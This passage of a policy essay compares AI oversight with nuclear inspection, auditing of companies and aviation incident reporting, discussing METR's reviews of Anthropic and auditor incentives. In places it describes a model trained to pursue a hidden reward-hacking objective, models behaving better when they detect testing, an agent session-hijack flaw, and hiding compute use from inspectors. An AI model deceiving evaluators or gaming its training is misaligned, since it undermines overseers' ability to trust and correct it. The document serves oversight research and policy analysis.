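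This arrangement is slightly older than the accident usually associated with it, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC's predecessor began a pilot in 1974 that ran until October 1976, and the NRC posted 20 inspectors to plants in 1978. The accident at first slowed the programme because the response took up staff. The NRC had 40 inspectors on site in September 1979, nine short of its goal, but planned to have 157 a year later. By 1981 every operating site had one.

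The NRC (1999) gives resident inspectors three main functions: direct inspection, early response to events, and knowledge of the plant's condition. Visiting teams can inspect directly and, with some delay, respond to events. It is harder for them to know the plant's condition, because that knowledge comes from seeing the same equipment on hundreds of ordinary days.

Since 2000 the NRC has also decided in advance how it will respond to what inspectors find. The NRC called its previous method of assessment "inconsistent, overly subjective". Under the Reactor Oversight Process, each inspection finding gets a colour. Power Magazine explains that green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high, and that every colour except green brings extra inspections. The plants' own performance figures get colours too. Each quarter the NRC uses all the colours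 to place every reactor in one of five columns, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. Reactors with only green results are in the first column and get routine inspection. The NRC does not allow reactors in the fifth column to operate.

Even a modest lapse can bring a reactor extra inspection. The NRC's *Action Matrix* shows the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey in the second column because of one white performance indicator from the second quarter of 2016, which led to a supplemental inspection on top of the routine programme. Because the response is fixed beforehand, companies have less to gain from arguing over each case, and inspectors have less room to be lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, considers the process better than its predecessor.

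But the process can respond only to what inspectors and companies reveal. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water that contained boric acid had leaked through the nozzle for years and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Less than a centimetre of stainless-steel lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

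Davis-Besse had resident inspectors throughout this period. Rust and boric acid, both signs of the leak, had repeatedly clogged filters inside the building. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of December, but the agency accepted a date in February. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. It found that the NRC had regarded the owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, and so had inspected less and asked fewer questions. FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that its staff had misled the NRC about the state of the lid.

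The NRC now cites plants' good record as its reason for inspecting all of them less. In March 2026 it announced an estimated 38% cut in baseline inspection, which every plant gets regardless of its record, from about 2,000 hours per site each year to roughly 1,240. NRC engineering teams will now inspect every three years instead of every year. According to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the staff had already told inspectors in 2025 to complete only the minimum number of samples for each procedure. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant operators will lead their own security drills by 2028 while the NRC observes.

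The NRC argues that some areas took a lot of inspectors' time and produced very few findings. It is keeping two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Few findings may well mean that the plants are safe, but they may also mean that inspections deter carelessness, or that inspectors are missing something, as they did at Davis-Besse. The sampling rule gives a rough idea of the loss. Cutting 295 checks by 38% leaves 183, which lowers the chance of catching at least one of 100 false records from 95% to 84%. The real loss may be smaller, because inspecting a reactor differs from sampling records and the NRC can concentrate its remaining hours on the riskiest equipment. In a letter of 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms on safety.

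### What each kind of access adds

An AI inspector can ask for several kinds of access, and the more intrusive ones answer questions that the others can't.

Query access lets the inspector send inputs to a system and read its outputs, which is enough for many useful tests. An inspector of the welfare agency's system could submit 10,000 invented claims in pairs that differ only in working hours, and count how often the claimant with irregular hours gets the worse decision. But queries can't rule out behaviour the inspector didn't think to test for, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual.

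Access to a model's internals includes its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour) and the intermediate calculations behind each answer. An inspector with this access can search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and can briefly retrain a copy to see which dangerous abilities the safety training hid but did not remove. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that a US agency investigating an incident should get extensive query access, some access to internals, and the relevant documents and test results. Ortega argues that access to internals would mainly speed up an investigation that still relied on queries, because the tools then available could not reliably explain why a model produced a particular output.

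Training records help an inspector find out where a behaviour came from. If the welfare model learned from the decisions of caseworkers who had turned away people with irregular hours, the regulator would see this in the records and know that a new filter on the outputs was the wrong repair. The records also include tests that the developer ran but did not publish.

An experiment published by Anthropic researchers in 2025 suggests how much the additional access can matter. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the automated scoring used in its training, and gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The evidence is limited because the experiment had only four teams and one planted flaw, and it can't separate the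 effect of having the weights from that of having the data.

Inspectors can use interviews to learn what nobody wrote down, such as why the company dropped a test or which manager overruled an objection to a release. Interviews work best alongside documents, because an inspector who has read the test results knows what to ask. Employees need to be able to talk without a manager in the room. The NRC's resident inspectors have an advantage because a worker who would never make a formal complaint may mention a worry in passing to someone she sees every day.

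An inspector with a permanent desk at an AI developer would see models in internal use months before any customer does, and would know when a safeguard was switched off for an afternoon. The drawbacks are considerable. Resident inspectors may come to see things as the company does, and each person with access to the weights is another target for thieves. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by letting inspectors run their tests on the company's machines and take away only the results.

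### What governments can reach today

Government AI institutes have mostly gained access to AI systems with the companies' consent. The UK set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 without statutory power to compel companies to open their systems. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after their release. Private evaluators such as METR also get access by agreement.

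Inspectors can learn a lot from access that a company grants voluntarily. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given the British institute model versions with some safeguards removed, unpublished details of how the safeguards worked, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. American testers found that an attacker could take over the computer session of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and impersonate its user on other websites, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. But a company can narrow or end voluntary access, and it has most reason to do so when it has something to hide.

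In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office legal authority to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. The office may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so they have been used little.

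For high-risk systems such as the welfare agency's, Article 74 gives national authorities access to the documentation and training data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Starting with less intrusive methods is sensible, but a provider can delay an inspection by disputing whether the authority has exhausted them. Neither article provides for a resident inspector in a developer's offices.

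### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Researchers disagree about whether AI oversight should copy nuclear inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of these stress its limitations. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and changes faster than institutions can respond. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. No event has created agreement about the danger of AI like the agreement about nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even with that agreement.

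The most serious difficulty is that a model's weights can be copied. The material balance works because plutonium taken from a plant is no longer there. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so a balance of the weights would show no loss. In a work that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through its hardware, acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

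Inspectors can count chips and the hours they run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, enough to supply 240,000 chip-hours a day. If job logs account for 225,000 and idle time and maintenance for 9,000, then 6,000 chip-hours are unexplained. An inspector could check the idle time against the electricity meter. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the unexplained hours amount to about 2 × 10^22 operations a day. At that rate, it would take almost 13 years to reach the 10^26 operations above which California's SB 53 classifies a model as a frontier model. Secretly running a stolen model, or fine-tuning it for a new purpose, would take far less computation and could easily fit within the unexplained hours. Comparing chip-hours supplied with chip-hours accounted for is therefore much better at exposing a large hidden training run than misuse of an existing model.

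Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison doesn't have to supply a template to be useful. It also provides concepts and warnings, and it helps to learn that a nuclear rule would fail for AI. This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but not for building an inspectorate on the nuclear model. Baker, another scholar in the review, gives a stronger argument. After analysing successes and failures in nuclear arms control, Baker argued that the problems of verifying AI agreements might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and governments develop the methods and institutions ahead of time.

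*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they run, and finds that fifteen build on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But most commercial tools assume that the company running the model is honest, so commercial use does not make these methods ready for inspectors. None of the twenty was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and was slightly more cautious on the other two. They cover large commercial services and mostly do not apply to models that people run on their own computers.

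Ansari's result is discouraging for an international inspectorate, whose hardest cases would be governments that hide what they are doing. A national regulator is in a better position because frontier developers and their data centres have known addresses, and a legislature can give inspectors the right to enter and make it a crime to mislead them. The NRC is therefore a more useful model for AI than the IAEA, at least inside one country. However, one reactor under the NRC's oversight corroded for years while its resident inspectors worked at the plant.

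## Outside auditors and who supervises them

Private evaluators already do some of the work at AI companies that the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. But they are there by invitation, and the company can usually limit what they see or publish. How far outsiders can rely on an audit depends on those limits, on who pays the auditor, and on whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

### Four levels of assurance

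*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors should state how much confidence each audit of a frontier developer can support, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
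| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year |

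An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. She might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but outsiders learn little from it about the company's other models, and the auditor would not notice a training run that the company kept secret.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She reruns some of the company's safety tests, checks that the model she examined is the one customers get, and compares written policy with what staff say they do. These checks can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. She could conclude that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model. She still assumes that the areas she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

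At AAL-3, auditors can examine everything the company does and should catch most concealment. They assume only that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for cases in which outsiders expect the company to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The audit covers the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can still mislead. A developer may control its flagship chatbot well while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. It may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

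Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Both levels need reliable accounts of chip use, which are still hard to produce, and AAL-4 also needs hardware attestation that withstands attacks such as TEE.fail. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-3 also requires an institution that receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. None existed, so Brundage and colleagues proposed one.

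### When a finding expires

Providers change their systems so often that an audit finding can become wrong within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded automatically until an auditor had checked again.

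Some audit findings would go out of date faster than others, so auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor settings continuously.

This would be demanding, because at DeepSeek's pace of releases, a finding tied to a single release would have lasted about two months on average, and an AAL-2 audit could easily take longer. There is also no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. Reviewing every small update would take up nearly all of the auditors' time, but if the company decided which updates mattered, it could keep an outdated certificate indefinitely.

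### What METR could see at Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews of a frontier developer are those of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. These reviews vary widely in depth.

For the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days of API access. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This is roughly an AAL-1 engagement.

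Even a review of documents can find real faults. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's report had shown this. The report relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on tests it had run.

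Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered a different danger, that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. Their METR review, published on 20 October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that appeared only in the private version, they also judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

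By then Anthropic had announced better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

On 5 November, METR published its most detailed investigation, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing use, according to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). They did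 not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but were quite uncertain.

METR's access also exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. In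 its companion review of the same risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa adds that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's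 work harder to check.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that accountants in the same position might have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR has repeatedly published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, so the ties evidently have not made its reviews worthless.

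Redaction is the harder problem, because a more independent auditor would face it too. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the evaluators and the company. Cotra works at METR, whose November report fell well short of this standard because of redactions. Some of the withheld evidence may be genuine trade secrets. Other industries usually solve this problem by letting a public authority read the confidential material, but so far no authority is known to have read METR's full findings.

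### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors. All six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general) on 29 September 2026. The Accord set no deadlines, but the administration and the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) lists these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

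The promises are voluntary, so the Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. It also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise even if the auditor reported nothing for two years. The order of the deadlines is odd too, since the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due, and the company writes those standards itself.

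The Accord also does not define what qualifications or independence an auditor needs, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One company could therefore hire a demanding evaluator for a year while another bought a short review from the firm that designed its controls, and both would comply. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is valid.

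### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor knows that a harsh report may lose them the client.

Let L be the future profit that an auditor expects to lose by reporting bad news, c the chance that someone catches a false report, and P the penalty for it. If money is all that matters to the auditor, a false report pays when

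L > c × P

Suppose a contract earns an auditor $200,000 in profit each year and could run for five more years, and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. The auditor's expected loss from a critical report, L, is then 0.5 × 5 × $200,000 = $500,000. If one false report in ten comes to light, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make honest reporting more profitable. Most auditors care about their reputation and many are honest regardless of incentives, but oversight should not depend on either.

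In other fields, it helps to limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that comes from any one client, usually to 10% or 15%. Frontier AI has too few companies for those limits to work. An auditor that worked equally for all six signatories of the Accord, and for nobody else, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the limit may need to be higher, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client.

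When an evaluator works unpaid, L no longer includes a fee, but it still includes access. METR needs access for research it could not do anywhere else, and a company that disliked its findings could end that access. Donors can also stop giving, and an evaluator that relies on them may never be large enough to audit a whole industry.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013.

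Researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system, which ran for two years. Each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, so neither side could choose the other. A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly and leave a modest profit. Soon after the audits, independent engineers visited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements at the same chimneys. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

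Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for airborne particles. The re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as though the auditors had chosen them so that plants would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the false reports.

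The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. This modest change probably happened only because plants expected the regulator to act on the reports. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

In the inequality, random assignment and central payment brought L close to zero, and the re-checks raised c. The researchers tested these measures as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, and there is no reason to expect the cheapest part alone to have the full effect.

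This is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the two numbers, but much of METR's work involves judging ambiguous evidence, and two competent teams could honestly disagree. Tests of a fixed model version are much closer to a chimney reading. If the developer has to keep the version that the auditor examined, another team can rerun a random selection of the tests months later.

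### Enron and the supervisor of auditors

The American energy company Enron hid debts and inflated profits for years before it went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

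Accountants in the United States had until then largely supervised each other. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that a peer review by its rival Deloitte had found Andersen's auditing practice sound. Congress replaced this arrangement in July 2002, after an even larger fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. The board's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies.

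Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of the board, rather than management, now has to hire them. The Act also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Congress reduced L somewhat through these rules and relied on inspections to raise c.

Every year the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. In 2024 its inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms the figure was 20%. These figures don't measure how many company accounts are wrong, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits and an opinion can be correct even if the work behind it was poor. Still, the rates are high for a profession that had been inspected for two decades.

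There is better evidence that inspection helps. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors open to inspection with auditors that were not. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, he found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

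The PCAOB, which supervises auditors, has had failures of its own. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the audit firm KPMG used help from current and former PCAOB staff to get confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and they reworked some of the files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI supervisor could make such changes detectable by having auditors publish a digital fingerprint of each finished file before it chooses which files to inspect.

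The PCAOB has also had to defend its existence. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to strike down the board but made its members easier for the SEC to dismiss. President Trump's February 2020 budget proposed merging the board into the SEC. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have done so, and the provision fell only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that it did not belong in that kind of bill. Supporters of the merger argued that it would save money and remove duplication, while opponents feared that the SEC would lose the board's experienced inspectors. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

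### Remedies for AI

Government assignment of evaluators follows the Gujarat trial most closely. A public body would collect a levy from developers, choose the evaluator for each audit and pay it. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate, yearly AAL-2 audits of all six signatories would cost $6 million, a small sum for these companies. The shortage of evaluators is a more serious obstacle than cost. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies, and only two or three teams may be qualified for specialised work such as testing biological risks. A lottery among three teams would repeatedly assign each team to the same developers, but it would still stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator it disliked, which is the main purpose of assignment.

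Accreditation would set a minimum level of competence and independence and fill the gap that Desai identified in the Accord. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with extra endorsements for specialised subjects. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published a standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Assigning auditors by lottery requires accreditation, since somebody has to decide who may enter. But accreditation alone does little about bad incentives. Arthur Andersen was licensed, and so were many of the pollution auditors who reported readings just below the limit.

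A supervisor of auditors would reopen finished audits and withdraw accreditation from those who had done them badly. Brundage and colleagues want one modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards. Such a body would need the unredacted evidence. That would partly solve the problem with METR's November report, because someone other than METR and Anthropic could then check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. Its work would be harder than the PCAOB's because AI safety lacks the detailed standards that accounting has to inspect against.

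Governments could go further and license private companies to regulate developers, as Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and each developer would have to buy the services of one licensed regulator but could choose which. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given some legal protection to developers certified by private bodies, but it stalled in committee. Competition among regulators might produce better methods than a slow public agency would. It would also make the conflict of interest stronger, because developers would be choosing their regulator as well as their auditor. The government would have to revoke licences readily to keep regulators from competing to be lenient.

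The most promising approach is probably to accredit auditors first, then assign them to audits and pay them centrally, with a supervisor repeating a random sample of their work. Private verifiers could be added later, once the supervisor has shown that it can tell good audits from bad ones.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of mandatory audits expect companies to buy the cheapest acceptable certificate and auditors to check whatever is easiest to document. The public would then trust AI systems more without any better reason to.

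Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used a tool covered by the law, but outsiders could not tell, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The city's enforcement was also weak. Its consumer agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and reported 17 possible cases in December 2025.

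An audit can also be diligent and still miss serious wrongdoing. For years the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly filling many of them with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance and mainly checked paperwork, so the company could hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

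Cotra thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims about loss of human control, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk and the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. A compulsory checklist adopted now might write immature methods into law. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish the evidence.

Audits usually turn into box-ticking for identifiable reasons, and regulators can remove some of them. Gujarat's audits had been mandatory and nearly useless for years, and auditors became much more honest once they no longer depended on the plants they audited. After the implant scandal, the European Union required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits. Cotra objects to fixed checklists, so a law could require the audit but let the auditor choose the tests and follow unexpected leads, as Brundage and colleagues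 also recommend. It could also require her to state the assurance level and publish a list of what she was not allowed to see.

This is a good reply to the claim that audits must fail, but a law could still require audits before anyone has fixed the incentives. If Congress made the Accord's present terms compulsory, developers would write the standards and choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants hired the people who measured their chimney emissions.

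## Reporting and investigating incidents

Auditors examine a company on a schedule, but some of the best evidence about a system appears only when something goes wrong. Outsiders can learn from an incident if someone has to report it, keep the evidence and let an independent person examine it. Aviation and medicine have the longest experience with this. Their methods differ because a plane crash is obvious, while a drug can cause harm for years before anyone notices.

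### From a crash to a recommendation

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. American rules require an airline to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, immediately after an accident. Airlines must also report certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight or a flight control failure. They must preserve the wreckage, recordings and paperwork until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them.

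The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires this kind of independence. It also makes preventing accidents and incidents the only purpose of an investigation, so investigators do not assign blame or legal liability.

Investigators who are separate from the regulator can criticise it, and in this case they had good reason to. In just over three years before the crash, airliners and helicopters came close to each other near the airport 15,214 times, according to the FAA's data. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, yet the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

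The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, but with about 400 staff it can't employ experts on every aircraft. It therefore brings in specialists from the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA, who help gather facts but have no say in what the NTSB concludes about the cause. RAND warned in 2000 that companies facing lawsuits might use this role to protect themselves. A body investigating AI incidents would have the same problem, since few people outside a developer know how its systems work.

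Investigators can warn people before the final report is finished. Six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use. The final report, adopted a year after the crash, contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must answer each recommendation addressed to it within 90 days. The NTSB publishes and grades the answers, so anyone can see which recommendations are still open and whether the agency considers the response acceptable.

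But nobody has to follow a recommendation. One of the 50 would require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position and speed of nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, testified that the collision would not have happened if the airliner had carried it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The NTSB had already called for it after a 2019 collision in Alaska, but the FAA still did not require it.

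Congress can turn a recommendation into law. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that NTSB chair Homendy told senators it should. The NTSB refused to support a House bill that did not fully carry out its recommendations, and by late March 2026 House leaders had revised the bill with the agency's technical help. Keeping the investigator separate from the regulator makes its criticism more credible, but it also means the investigator depends on others to act on that criticism.

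### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed in the same way. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone the author for details. They then remove the names, return the identifying slip as proof of filing, and add the account to a public database. They also alert the FAA to urgent hazards.

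People who report incidents get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent and she filed a report within ten days. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and it does not apply to anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

Accident rates are a better measure of danger than the roughly 100,000 reports NASA receives each year, because people also file reports to protect themselves, and a rise may only mean that more people know about the immunity. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Reporting and investigation probably contributed to this 39-fold fall, but nobody can say how much, because engines, navigation,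 collision warnings and training all improved during the same period.

### Finding rare harms in voluntary reports

Drug regulators usually look for patterns across reports rather than investigating a single event such as a crash. Doctors, patients and companies voluntarily send them millions of reports of people who took a drug and later fell ill. Most of these people would have fallen ill anyway, so regulators check whether one kind of illness appears unusually often among the reports for one drug.

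A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports for the drug that mention the illness, b is the number that don't, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose 20 of 200 reports for a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 50,000 for all other drugs. The shares are 10% and 1%, so the PRR is 10. If the new drug were like the others, about two of its 200 reports would mention liver failure.

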